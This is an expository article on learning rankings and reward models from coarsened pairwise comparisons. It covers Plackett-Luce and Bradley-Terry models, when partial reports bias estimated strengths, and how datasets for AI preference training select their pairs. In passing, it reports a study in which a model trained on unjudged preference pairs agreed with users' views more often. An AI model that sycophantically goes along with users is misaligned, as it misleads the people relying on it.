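# Learning rankings and reward models from coarsened pairwise preferences: what gets biased and when the order is still right

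## Full rankings, single comparisons and what is lost between them

Preference learning is the branch of statistics and machine learning that works out how people order options from the choices they report. People usually report far less than the full order they have in mind. For example, four judges each read three answers, A, B and C, to the same question. Each judge ranks all three mentally but reports only one comparison. The table gives the four orders and two versions of what the judges might report.

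| Judge | Order in the judge's head | If judges report their first and second | If judges report their first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A over B | A over C |
| 2 | A, B, C | A over B | A over C |
| 3 | B, A, C | B over A | B over C |
| 4 | A, C, B | A over C | A over B |

The third column gives no information about B against C, although three of the four judges prefer B. It also has A beating B by two reports to one, while the judges favour A by three to one. The reports in both columns are truthful and come from the same judges with the same opinions, but A never loses in the fourth column.

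A *full ranking* is a judge's complete order of all K options. The analyst usually sees only part of it, and *coarsening* is the process that produces that part. Coarsening leaves out options but never reverses the order of a pair. When it depends on the options' positions in the judge's ranking, standard statistical models estimate the options' strengths incorrectly but often still rank them correctly.

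Developers of AI systems use comparisons of this kind in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two responses to a prompt, a model fitted to those comparisons scores new responses, and further training pushes the language model towards high scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey the method from a statistical perspective in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The fitted model is usually the Bradley-Terry model, but Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) warn in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that real data may violate its assumptions.

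### A model of full rankings

Working out what coarsening does to the data requires a model of the rankings before coarsening. The Plackett-Luce model is the common choice. It gives each option i a positive number $\theta_i$, its *strength*, whose logarithm is the option's *score* (or, in AI work, its reward). The places in a ranking fill from the top down, and at each place every option still left has a chance proportional to its strength. If $\theta_{(r)}$ is the strength of the option in place r, a ranking π has probability

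$$P_\theta(\pi)=\prod_{r=1}^{K}\frac{\theta_{(r)}}{\theta_{(r)}+\theta_{(r+1)}+\dots+\theta_{(K)}}.$$

Suppose answers A, B and C have strengths 14, 5 and 1. A takes first place with probability 14/20. B then takes second place with probability 5/(5 + 1) = 5/6, which leaves C last. The ranking A, B, C therefore has probability 14/20 × 5/6 = 7/12, or about 0.583. The same steps give the probabilities of the other five rankings.

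| Ranking | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 14/20 × 5/6 | 0.583 |
| A, C, B | 14/20 × 1/6 | 0.117 |
| B, A, C | 5/20 × 14/15 | 0.233 |
| B, C, A | 5/20 × 1/15 | 0.017 |
| C, A, B | 1/20 × 14/19 | 0.037 |
| C, B, A | 1/20 × 5/19 | 0.013 |

Only the ratios of the strengths matter, so strengths of 28, 10 and 2 would produce the same table. The most probable ranking always lists the options from strongest to weakest.

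*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, a survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), describes a second way to picture the model. Each judge forms an impression of each option equal to its score plus random noise (from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided), then sorts the options by impression. Judges disagree because their noise differs. The model is also restricted by Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on the other options. In the standard counterexample, a traveller is equally likely to choose a car or a red bus. Adding an identical blue bus should split the bus share and leave the car's share unchanged, but under the axiom the car's share falls too. Near-duplicate answers to a prompt could cause the same problem.

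### From full rankings to pairs

How often does A stand above B? Adding the three rankings in which it does gives 0.583 + 0.117 + 0.037 = 0.737, which is 14/19, or 14/(14 + 5). C's strength has dropped out, and this happens for any number of options. Fill the places from the top and wait for the first place that goes to either A or B. The chances at that place are $\theta_A/S$ and $\theta_B/S$, where S is the total strength of whatever is left. S is the same in both, so it cancels. For any two options, then,

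$$P(i \text{ above } j)=\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i+\theta_j}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), Ernst Zermelo devised it in the 1920s to rate chess players, Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Luce derived it from his choice axiom in 1959. The odds that i stands above j in the full rankings are $\theta_i/\theta_j$. These are the *true odds*. In the example, they are 14 to 5 for A against B, 14 to 1 for A against C and 5 to 1 for B against C.

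Analysts normally fit the model by maximum likelihood, meaning that they look for the strengths under which the reports they have would have been most probable. Write $w_{ij}$ for the number of reports that put i over j. The quantity to maximise is

$$\ell(\theta)=\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\log\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i+\theta_j}.$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives one equation per option:

$$\sum_j w_{ij}=\sum_j (w_{ij}+w_{ji})\,\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i+\theta_j}.$$

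The left side is the number of comparisons that option i won. The right side is the number it should expect to win, given its opponents and how often it met them. With two options the answer is just the ratio of wins. With more there is generally no closed formula, and Zermelo's method is to guess some strengths, divide each option's wins by $\sum_j (w_{ij}+w_{ji})/(\theta_i+\theta_j)$ to get a better guess, and repeat. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the same equation into

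$$\theta_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,\theta_j/(\theta_i+\theta_j)}{\sum_j w_{ji}/(\theta_i+\theta_j)},$$

which reaches the same answer, in some cases over a hundred times faster.

Suppose each pair of answers is compared 1,140 times and the results match the true odds exactly, so that A beats B 840 times and C 1,064 times, and B beats C 950 times. If all strengths start equal and are updated in the order A, B, C, one pass of Zermelo's method puts A at 5.9 times the strength of C, while one pass of Newman's puts it at 9.9 times. With more passes, both converge to the true ratio of 14. Han, Lu and Xu (2026) show in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* that Newman's method can fail to converge if all the strengths are updated at once instead of one at a time.

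Ford proved in 1957 that a finite answer exists only if, for every way of splitting the options into two groups, each group contains an option that has beaten one in the other group. The four judges' reports fail this test in both columns. In the first-and-second column, C never wins, so its estimated strength falls to zero. In the first-and-last column, A never loses, so its estimated strength grows without limit. Newman solves this by adding a mild prior assumption that an option's chance of beating an average one is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

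More data solves that problem, but it does not correct a wrong assumption about where the comparisons came from. The equations take the number of times i met j as given, and Han and colleagues state that they assume it is independent of the strengths. Fang and colleagues say this assumption is usual in the field, but add that in real networks the choice of whom to compare may be linked to the outcome.

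### Two steps: a ranking, then a report

Heitjan and Rubin (1991) studied the general problem in *Ignorability and Coarse Data*. They called data *coarse* when the analyst sees only a set that contains the exact value, as with a rounded age or the survival time of a patient still alive when the study ended, and asked when the analyst may ignore the coarsening process. Their main condition, *coarsened at random*, requires every exact value in the set to have had the same chance of producing that observation. They also required the parameters of the data and of the coarsening to be distinct. Heitjan later warned in *Ignorability and coarse data: some biomedical examples* that ignoring a random coarsening process can seriously mislead.

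Couso and Hüllermeier carried this way of thinking over to rankings, with one comparison per person as the data. The report "A over B" becomes the set of full rankings that agree with it, which for three answers are A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B. With a third author they gave the idea its present form: Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017), in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, describe the data in two steps. A full ranking π arises with probability $P_\theta(\pi)$, and a coarsening process with its own parameters λ then turns π into the report τ:

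$$P(\tau,\pi)=P_\theta(\pi)\cdot P_\lambda(\tau\mid\pi).$$

Without further restriction, the second factor cannot realistically be estimated, because it involves on the order of $2^K K!$ probabilities, about 3.7 billion for ten options. There are also coarsening processes under which no method would work. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues give the example of a process that deletes A from every ranking except those where A comes last. A would then lose every comparison it appeared in, however popular it was.

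Their way out is *rank-dependent coarsening*, which selects positions in the ranking without regard to which options hold them. When each judge reports one pair, the whole process comes down to the numbers λ(r,s), with r < s, where λ(r,s) is the probability that the judge reveals the options in places r and s. They add up to 1, and there are K(K−1)/2 of them, so three for three answers and 45 for ten. Judges who always report their first and second choices have λ(1,2) = 1. The probability that a judge reports "i over j" is

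$$q_{ij}=\sum_{\pi:\; i \text{ above } j} P_\theta(\pi)\;\lambda(\pi(i),\pi(j)),$$

where π(i) is the place of option i. For A over B, with strengths 14, 5 and 1, the sum has three terms:

$$q_{AB}=0.583\,\lambda(1,2)+0.117\,\lambda(1,3)+0.037\,\lambda(2,3).$$

For B over A the coefficients are 0.233, 0.017 and 0.013. The ratio $q_{AB}/q_{BA}$ gives the *observed odds*, the odds that A wins among the comparisons of A and B that the analyst sees. If all three λ equal 1/3, the common factor cancels and the observed odds are 0.737 to 0.263, which is 14 to 5 again, so picking two ranks evenly at random does not change the odds. With other values of λ, the terms are weighted unequally and the observed odds generally differ from the true ones.

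Heitjan and Rubin's condition leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the analyst reads a report as "A over B". If judges always report their first and second choices, the three rankings that agree with the report would have produced it with probabilities 1, 0 and 0, so the data are not coarsened at random. With equal λ, the probabilities are 1/3 each and the condition holds. Among rank-dependent processes that reveal one pair, only equal λ satisfies the condition, because the rankings that agree with "A over B" put the two answers in every possible pair of places.

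*Learning to Rank from Incomplete Rankings* (Migali, Genalti and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea in a more general setting. The process can reveal any consistent set of comparisons between positions, such as that first place beats all the others, without revealing how the others are ordered. The paper also allows ranking models well beyond Plackett-Luce.

### Choosing the pair before the judge looks

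If an experimenter picks two of the three answers at random and shows the judge only those, each pair comes up equally often. When the pair is A and C, the judge prefers A with probability 14/15, exactly as in the Bradley-Terry model. If the judge instead reads all three and reports the top two, A and B make up 82% of the reports, A and C 15%, and B and C 3%. (The first figure is the probability that C comes last, 0.583 + 0.233, and the others are calculated the same way.) C enters a comparison only when the judge ranks it first or second, so judges who rank C last contribute no comparisons involving it.

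The lopsided counts are a symptom of the problem here, not its cause. An organiser who matched A with B most of the time because both were popular would also get lopsided counts, but each comparison would still follow the Bradley-Terry model, because the organiser chose the pair without knowing how this particular judge would rank it. Han and colleagues assume that the choice of pair is independent of the strengths, which is more than the analyst strictly needs. It is enough that the choice carries no information about the ranking of the judge who answers. Unfortunately, a file with one column of winners and one of losers looks the same whether or not this condition holds.

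### The order, the strengths or the whole process

How much this matters depends on what the analyst wants to know. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues distinguish three goals, the easiest of which is recovering the order of the options. For this goal, the estimated strengths can be wrong as long as they are in the right order. Estimates of 6, 4 and 1 in place of 14, 5 and 1 would still rank A above B above C.

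Recovering the strengths themselves is harder. Predicting how often A beats B requires the ratio of their strengths, and an estimate of 6 to 4 would suggest 60% when the truth is 74%. Collecting more reports of the same kind doesn't correct this bias and only makes the analyst more confident in the wrong answer.

The most demanding goal is to learn both the strengths and the coarsening. This is not always possible, even when there are fewer unknowns than free probabilities to estimate them from. With three answers and rank-dependent pairs, there are two free strength ratios and two free values of λ, while the six possible reports have five free probabilities. But if all the strengths are equal, every full ranking is equally likely, so each report has probability 1/6 whatever λ is, and no amount of data can reveal how the judges chose what to report. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues therefore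 pursued the first goal and looked for methods that could reach it without estimating λ.

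## Finding out how the comparisons came to be observed

To find out how each pair got into a file, the analyst has to turn to the documentation, the instructions to the judges or the code that built the file. Four questions usually settle the matter:

1. Who or what picked the two options, and had the judge already ranked them?
2. If so, did the rule for picking the pair use only positions, such as first and last?
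3. Could judges call a tie, skip a comparison or leave without reporting?
4. Did anyone remove comparisons or options afterwards, and on what grounds?

The answers separate three cases. Pairs are *fixed in advance* when the choice of pair carries no information about how the judge who answers ranks the options. The simplest way to ensure this is to draw pairs at random before the judge sees them. *Rank-dependent coarsening* selects positions after the judge has ranked the options. Otherwise the data are *selective*, meaning that whether a comparison appears depends on which option won, which options hold the positions, or how close the judgement was. One selective step makes the whole dataset selective. For example, if an organiser draws every pair at random but judges skip the hard ones, the dataset contains only the easy ones.

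A shop that shows every visitor its best-sellers fixes the comparisons in advance. If it instead picks items from each visitor's browsing history, the data are selective, because those items reflect what the visitor likes.

### Three terms from the study of missing data

Migali and colleagues call comparisons *missing completely at random* when their absence does not depend on where the options stand in the judge's ranking, and *missing not at random* when it does. Pairs fixed in advance are missing completely at random. Rank-dependent and selective data are both missing not at random, so this label covers data that often give the right order as well as data that may reverse it. The label is therefore too coarse to be of much use to an analyst who only wants the order.

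When each judge reports one comparison, Heitjan and Rubin's *coarsened at random* (every ranking that agrees with a report had the same chance of producing it) amounts to the same thing as missing completely at random. The proof is short. Suppose the condition holds, and let $c_{ij}$ be the probability that a judge who ranks i above j reports "i over j". Take any ranking in which i stands directly above j, and swap the two. Every other pair keeps its order, so every other report keeps its probability. The probabilities add up to 1 before and after the swap, which is possible only if $c_{ij}=c_{ji}$. The pair therefore has the same chance of appearing whatever the judge's ranking. (If judges may stay silent, silence counts as one more report, which agrees with every ranking, and the argument still works.)

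One of the two conditions can hold without the other when a judge makes several comparisons and the early answers determine the later pairs. Suppose each judge compares A with B, and then compares the winner with C. The second pair depends on the judge's ranking only through the first answer, which the analyst has, so the reports are coarsened at random. The analyst can ignore the selection as long as the analysis uses the joint probability of each judge's two reports. Treating the reports as separate Bradley-Terry comparisons gives a wrong answer. If A, B and C have strengths of 14, 5 and 1, B beats A for 26.3% of judges and ranks first for 25%, so B wins 95% of the recorded comparisons with C, although only 83% of all judges rank B above C.

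### How real datasets select their pairs

The best-known early example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI built using human judges. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The researchers extracted every pair, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons per ranking. Each pair of positions appears exactly once, so this step leaves the odds unchanged, but it makes the comparisons from one ranking highly correlated. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they switched to processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

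The InstructGPT data are still selective because the closest comparisons are missing. The labelling interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, and the researchers dropped ties before training. Labellers could also skip prompts where the task was very unclear, but this matters less because it removes whole rankings rather than particular pairs within them.

Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models, collects single comparisons. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a series of anonymous, randomized battles judged by a crowd. The random draw comes before the vote, so the pairs are fixed in advance. But if visitors who see little difference leave without voting, the votes are selective in the same way as the InstructGPT data.

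Voluntary feedback can also depend on rank. Migali and colleagues observe that users are more likely to comment on items they like very much or dislike. They model this in one simulation with 15 items by revealing the order of the top three and the order of the bottom three. Which items are revealed depends only on their positions in the ranking. The feedback would become selective if fans of some items commented more than fans of others.

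Many open datasets take their judgements from language models. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, scored by GPT-4 for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. For these scores, GPT-4 sees all four responses at once, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues say may keep its standards consistent. Tunstall and colleagues turned the scores into pairs to train Zephyr, a small chat model, with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The response with the highest mean score became "chosen". They picked the "rejected" response at random from the other three, rather than always using the lowest-scored one, because they wanted more variety and a harder task.

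In the notation for rank-dependent coarsening, the Zephyr rule is λ(1,2) = λ(1,3) = λ(1,4) = 1/3. Those are places among four responses, though, and an analyst may want to rank the models that wrote them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* page counts 17 models, with 24% of the combinations of model and prompt filled in, which matches four models per prompt. If the four are a random draw, the process is still rank-dependent, and its probabilities follow from counting. For the models in places r and s of the full 17 to form a pair, the draw must include both of them and two more from the 16 − r other models below r. There are 2,380 possible draws, and the model in place s then has a one-in-three chance of becoming the rejected one:

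$$\lambda(r,s)=\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{\binom{16-r}{2}}{2380}.$$

A given pair that includes the first-place model is therefore 105 times as likely to appear as a given pair whose higher-ranked model is in 14th place. The bottom three models never appear in a pair together.

The ranking behind these pairs also depends on how the analyst combines the qualities. *Helpful or Safe?* describes the binarized version of UltraFeedback as widely used. This version reduces four scores to one verdict per prompt, and the paper points out that it has to pick a winner even where helpfulness conflicts with safety. Different weights could change which response comes first. Anyone who doubts the rule can go back to the raw scores, but for an arena vote no fuller ranking was recorded.

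Later pipelines use similar rules. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports that for Tülu 3, an open chat model, GPT-4o rated answers from a pool of 22 models and the top-rated answer became the chosen one. *BEACON* (2025) describes a rule in which a language model writes 16 responses, a reward model scores them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses form the pair, so λ(1,16) = 1. The paper's own method also pairs the highest with the lowest, but it uses the scores to decide when to stop generating responses. The number of candidates therefore depends on their scores, and no single set of λ values describes the process.

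Some pipelines choose each pair before a model judges it. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), an algorithm picks two responses per prompt, and a large language model then scores each from 1 to 5 on four qualities. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with pairs for which the model in training implied the largest gap in reward, with labels from reward models and GPT-5 family models. Choosing pairs by the gap brought negligible gains in win rate. These pairs are also fixed in advance, because they are chosen before the judge answers.

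Fixing pairs in advance protects the odds within each pair, but the number of times each pair appears can still matter if the fitted model is too simple. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The language model in the example has only one adjustable number, and raising the probability of the first response lowers that of the second. DPO could rank the best response last. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO avoided this and raised the average reward.

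Nobody judged the pairs in part of the training data for Olmo 3, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that the developers took the chosen response from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model, Qwen 3 0.6B, assuming that the large model's response is better. They built all the pairs for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 this way. The filtering was also selective, because they filtered the chosen responses by topic and for mentions of other developers' models but left the rejected ones unfiltered. If we treat the two source models as the options being compared, the large one never loses, so its estimated strength grows without limit.

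A second Olmo 3 dataset combines 125,000 of these pairs with 125,000 that a GPT model judged and 10,000 from longer conversations. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model trained on the unjudged pairs alone went along with the user's view more often than one trained on the GPT-judged pairs alone. The responses also differ between the two sets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a judge, but it does show that the way developers construct pairs can affect a model's behaviour.

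Pairs can also come from pass-or-fail checks. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training data for an agent that operates web pages. An automatic checker passes or fails each step. The developers then look for two attempts that reached the same page, where one then took a passing action and the other a failing one, so two passes or two failures never form a pair.

| Data | Judge | How the pairs reach the file |
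|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | People | All pairs from each ranking, but selective because ties drop out |
| Chatbot Arena | People | Fixed in advance, but selective if undecided visitors do not vote |
| UltraFeedback pairs for Zephyr | GPT-4 | Rank-dependent: first place and a random other |
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o | Rank-dependent: first place and another |
| Best and worst of 16 responses | Reward model | Rank-dependent: first place and last |
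| ActiveUltraFeedback | Language model | Fixed in advance |
| Olmo 3, large model against small | None | No judgement to coarsen; filters on the chosen side |
| Steps of a web agent | Automatic checker | Selective: one pass and one failure |

### How much harm selective data can do

Some selective data are fairly harmless. Take the missing ties. In the picture where each judge's impression of an option is its score plus noise, suppose the judge calls a tie whenever two impressions differ by less than some threshold c. Write r for the true odds of A against B, and t for $e^c$. A then wins clearly with probability r/(r + t), and B with probability 1/(1 + tr), so the observed odds are

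$$\frac{r(1+tr)}{r+t}.$$

When A is the stronger option, the observed odds lie between r and r². If r is 2.8 and t is 2, about 27% of the comparisons are dropped as ties, and the odds rise from 2.8 to 3.85. Dropping ties exaggerates the gap between the options but does not reverse their order, provided that judges apply the same threshold whichever option is ahead.

The web agent's data behave in much the same way. If one action passes 90% of the time and another passes 80%, independently of each other, the better one wins 18% of the pairings and loses 8%. In the other 74%, both pass or both fail, so those pairings drop out of the data. The observed odds are 2.25 to 1 in favour of the better action, so the order is right.

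The danger is greater when the chance of a report depends on which option won. The observed odds are then

$$\text{observed odds}=\text{true odds}\times\frac{\text{share of A's wins that judges report}}{\text{share of B's wins that judges report}}.$$

The analyst does not see what share of each side's supporters report their preference. If the true odds are 14 to 5 in favor of A over B, A looks weaker once B's supporters are more than 2.8 times as likely to report as A's. If they are three times as likely, the observed odds are 14 to 15.

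In the extreme case, none of an option's wins are recorded. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues warn about a process that deletes A from every ranking unless A comes last. If A has a strength of 14 and its two rivals have strengths of 5 and 1, 70% of judges rank A first, but A appears only in the rankings of the 3% who place it last. A truly unpopular option that an organiser showed to only 3% of judges would also lose every recorded comparison. Weighting methods can correct some selective data, but they cannot correct this because there are no recorded wins for A to weight.

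Judges who each report exactly one comparison can produce the same failure. Suppose the strengths of A, B and C are 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005, so that 99% of judges rank A first. The third column of the table shows a selective process that reveals A only when A loses. The last column shows the same judges' reports under a rank-dependent rule that always reveals second and third place.

| Ranking | Share of judges | Selective process | Second and third place |
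|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 49.5% | B over C | B over C |
| A, C, B | 49.5% | C over B | C over B |
| B, A, C | 0.4975% | B over A | A over C |
| C, A, B | 0.4975% | C over A | A over B |
| B, C, A | 0.0025% | B over A | C over A |
| C, B, A | 0.0025% | B over A | B over A |

Under the selective process, every report that involves A is a defeat for A, and these defeats are more probable the weaker A is. Maximum likelihood therefore pushes A's strength to zero and, because B and C beat each other equally often, splits the rest evenly between them. As the data grow, the Bradley-Terry estimate tends to (0, 0.5, 0.5), which ranks the overwhelming favourite last. A mild prior of the kind Newman suggests would keep A's strength above zero but would still leave A last.

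Under the rank-dependent rule, A beats each of the others by about 200 to 1 and comes out first. The 99% of judges who rank A first report the same comparisons under both processes, so the whole difference comes from the other 1%.

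## Calculating the bias in the estimated strengths

Under rank-dependent coarsening, the bias depends only on the strengths θ and the probabilities λ(r,s). The formula for the probability of a report "i over j" is easier to use when sorted by places instead of by rankings:

$$q_{ij}=\sum_{r<s}\lambda(r,s)\;P(i\text{ in place }r,\ j\text{ in place }s).$$

If the observed odds $q_{ij}/q_{ji}$ match a Bradley-Terry model with strengths other than the true ones, maximum likelihood converges to those strengths, however often each pair appears. Comparing them with the true strengths gives the bias.

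### One group of judges, six reporting rules

Suppose 1,140 judges rank answers A, B and C in exactly the Plackett-Luce proportions for strengths 14, 5 and 1. Then 665 judges choose the order ABC, 133 choose ACB, 266 choose BAC, 19 choose BCA, 42 choose CAB and 15 choose CBA. If every judge reports only first and second place, A beats B 665 times and loses 266 times, so the observed odds of A beating B are 2.5. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues worked out this case, and the same counts can be used to calculate the odds under any other reporting rule.

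| Places revealed | Odds, A against B | Odds, A against C | Odds, B against C | Share of reports: A–B, A–C, B–C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two, evenly at random (true odds) | 2.8 | 14 | 5 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| First and second | 2.5 | 3.17 | 1.27 | 82%, 15%, 3% |
| Second and third | 2.8 | 14 | 5 | 5%, 25%, 70% |
| First and last | 7 | 44.3 | 6.33 | 13%, 60%, 27% |
| First and a random other | 2.8 | 14 | 5 | 48%, 38%, 15% |
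| Two neighbouring places, evenly at random | 2.52 | 6.54 | 4.62 | 43%, 20%, 36% |

Three of the six rules return the true odds, and the errors from the other three can be large. A beats C 93% of the time, but a model fitted to first-and-second reports would predict 76%, and one fitted to first-and-last reports would predict 98%. The order is still A, B, C in all six rows.

### Why first-and-second reports shrink the gaps

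For i to beat j in a first-and-second report, i has to take first place from the whole field and j has to take second place from what is left. With S for the sum of all the strengths,

$$q_{ij}=\frac{\theta_i}{S}\cdot\frac{\theta_j}{S-\theta_i},\qquad q_{ji}=\frac{\theta_j}{S}\cdot\frac{\theta_i}{S-\theta_j}.$$

Both expressions contain $\theta_i\theta_j/S$, which cancels:

$$\frac{q_{ij}}{q_{ji}}=\frac{S-\theta_j}{S-\theta_i}.$$

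For any number of options, this is a Bradley-Terry model in which option i has strength $1/(S-\theta_i)$. In the example the new strengths are 1/6, 1/15 and 1/19. Scaled so that C has strength 1, they are 3.17, 1.27 and 1 instead of 14, 5 and 1. Four options with strengths 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 would become about 0.31, 0.26, 0.23 and 0.20.

With only two options, $S-\theta_i$ is the strength of the other one, and the formula gives back the true ratio. With three or more, the formula shrinks the gap between any two options of unequal strength. If $i$ is stronger than $j$, the observed odds are below the true odds exactly when $\theta_j(S-\theta_j)<\theta_i(S-\theta_i)$. The right side minus the left is $(\theta_i-\theta_j)(S-\theta_i-\theta_j)$, which is positive as long as there is a third option.

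The shrinkage gets worse as options are added. If a favourite is twice as strong as each of its K − 1 equal rivals, its true odds of beating any one rival are 2, but the observed odds are K/(K − 1), which is 1.5 with three options and 1.07 with 16. In the 16-option case, the favourite appears to win 52% of its comparisons instead of the correct 67%.

The bias arises because preferences for the stronger option go unreported more often than preferences for the weaker one. In the example, 1,064 judges prefer A to C, but only 133 of them (12.5%) have A and C as their top two. Of the 76 who prefer C to A, 42 (55%) do. A strong option that misses first place usually comes second, so the reports include most of its losses. They omit most of its wins over weak options because weak options seldom come second or higher.

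### Why first-and-last reports exaggerate them

With three options, i beats j in a first-and-last report when i comes first and the remaining option, k, comes second. The probability is

$$q_{ij}=\frac{\theta_i}{S}\cdot\frac{\theta_k}{S-\theta_i}.$$

Dividing by $q_{ji}$ cancels $\theta_k/S$ and leaves a Bradley-Terry model with strengths $\theta_i/(S-\theta_i)$. Each strength is the option's odds of ranking first: 14 to 6 for A, 5 to 15 for B and 1 to 19 for C. The strengths are 44.3 for A and 6.33 for B when scaled so that C has strength 1.

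Each first-and-last strength is the true strength multiplied by the first-and-second strength, so the odds multiply too. For A against C, the true odds of 14 times the first-and-second odds of 3.17 give first-and-last odds of 44.3. Scores are logarithms of strengths, so the gaps between them add. The true gap between A and C is 2.64, first-and-second reports give 1.15, and first-and-last reports give their sum, 3.79.

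The exaggeration grows quickly with the number of options. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, used the favourite with equal rivals to prove that first-and-last comparisons give biased strengths. If the favourite is twice as strong as each rival, it ranks first with probability 2/(K + 1). To rank last it has to miss every earlier place, which happens with probability

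$$\frac{K-1}{K+1}\cdot\frac{K-2}{K}\cdots\frac{1}{3}=\frac{2}{K(K+1)}.$$

Each rival is equally likely to be at the other end of the ranking, so the favourite's observed odds of beating any one of them are the ratio of these two probabilities, which is K. A pipeline that pairs the best and worst of 16 responses would therefore turn true odds of 2 to 1 into 16 to 1, and the favourite would seem to win 94% of the time.

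### A rule that leaves the strengths intact

In the unbiased rows of the table, the probability of revealing a pair of places depends only on the better place of the two, so when the judge reveals a pair that includes first place, the other place is equally likely to be second or third.

This is enough to remove the bias for any number of options. Suppose $\lambda(r,s)=\mu(r)$ for every place s below r. A report "i over j" then arises when i takes some place r while j is still waiting, and the judge reveals r together with whatever place j ends up in. The chance of that last step is μ(r) wherever j lands, so j's exact place doesn't matter. Let R be a set of options that includes both i and j, and let $P_r(R)$ be the probability that exactly the options in R are still waiting when place r comes up. Option i takes the place with probability $\theta_i/\theta(R)$, where θ(R) is the total strength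 of R. Adding up the cases gives

$$q_{ij}=\theta_i\;\sum_r \mu(r)\sum_{R\ni i,j}\frac{P_r(R)}{\theta(R)}.$$

The double sum is the same for $q_{ji}$, because it treats i and j alike. It cancels, and the observed odds are $\theta_i/\theta_j$.

Revealing the last two places corresponds to a μ that is nonzero only at place K − 1, and revealing the first place and a random other corresponds to a μ that is nonzero only at place 1. Any mixture of such rules also works.

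The Zephyr pairs follow this rule if the four models behind each prompt are drawn at random, because λ(r,s) for the 17 models then depends only on r. If GPT-4's rankings also follow a Plackett-Luce model, the pairs give unbiased strengths for the models, even though some pairs of places appear far more often than others. Taking every pair from each ranking also follows the rule. *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) proves that this kind of estimate, from rankings of different lengths, converges to the true strengths as the number of options grows, if the comparisons connect the options well enough.

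Comparisons between a winner and the options it beat also have a guarantee for finite samples. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, studied algorithms that repeatedly pick a set of options and learn only which one wins. Among the sets that contain both i and j, they divide the wins of i by the combined wins of i and j. Once i and j have at least v wins between them, the chance that this share exceeds $\theta_i/(\theta_i+\theta_j)$ by η or more is at most $e^{-2v\eta^2}$. With 1,000 wins, the chance of an overestimate of five percentage points or more is at most 0.7%. The bound holds even if the algorithm uses earlier results to choose the next set.

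If judges rank only their bottom three options, each of these is compared with every option below it, and the pairs give unbiased strengths. If they rank only their top three, the first is compared with the second and third but never with the fourth, so the strengths are biased. The analyst can correct this by adding the implied comparisons, in which each of the three beats every option the judge left out. That requires knowing which options the judge was choosing from, which a file of winners and losers doesn't record.

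### Is the rule necessary?

For three options, a short calculation settles the question. Write a, b and c for λ(1,2), λ(1,3) and λ(2,3), and let k again be the third option. Then

$$q_{ij}=\frac{\theta_i}{S}\left[\frac{a\,\theta_j+b\,\theta_k}{\theta_j+\theta_k}+\frac{c\,\theta_k}{\theta_i+\theta_j}\right].$$

Swapping i and j gives $q_{ji}$ and leaves the term with c unchanged. The other term in the brackets is an average of a and b, with weights $\theta_j$ and $\theta_k$ in $q_{ij}$ and weights $\theta_i$ and $\theta_k$ in $q_{ji}$. If a = b, the two averages are equal and the odds are correct. Otherwise, the averages are equal only when $\theta_i=\theta_j$. So unless all the strengths are equal, the estimated strengths are unbiased only if first place is as likely to appear with second as with last.

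The formula also gives the direction of the bias. The gaps shrink when first place appears more often with second than with last (a > b), and grow when the reverse is true (b > a). Second-and-third reports add the same amount to both brackets, so they reduce the bias without changing its direction.

The general answer comes from work on *rank-breaking*, in which the analyst splits full rankings into pairs because methods for pairs are faster. The analyst chooses which positions to compare, whereas in coarsening the process that produced the data determines them. The expected counts are the same in both, so the theory also applies to coarsening. Pairs from the same ranking are correlated, which makes the estimates less certain than they would be with the same number of independent pairs but does not bias them.

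In *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues showed that their estimator for pairs recovers the Plackett-Luce strengths exactly when the observed odds of every pair equal the true odds. Comparing one place with all the places below it meets this condition, as do combinations of such comparisons, but comparing only neighbouring places meets it only if all the strengths are equal. Neighbouring pairs gave larger errors than all pairs in simulations with up to 1,000 rankings. They also did so on real rankings of ten kinds of sushi, but this is weaker evidence because the authors suspect that the Plackett-Luce model fits those rankings poorly.

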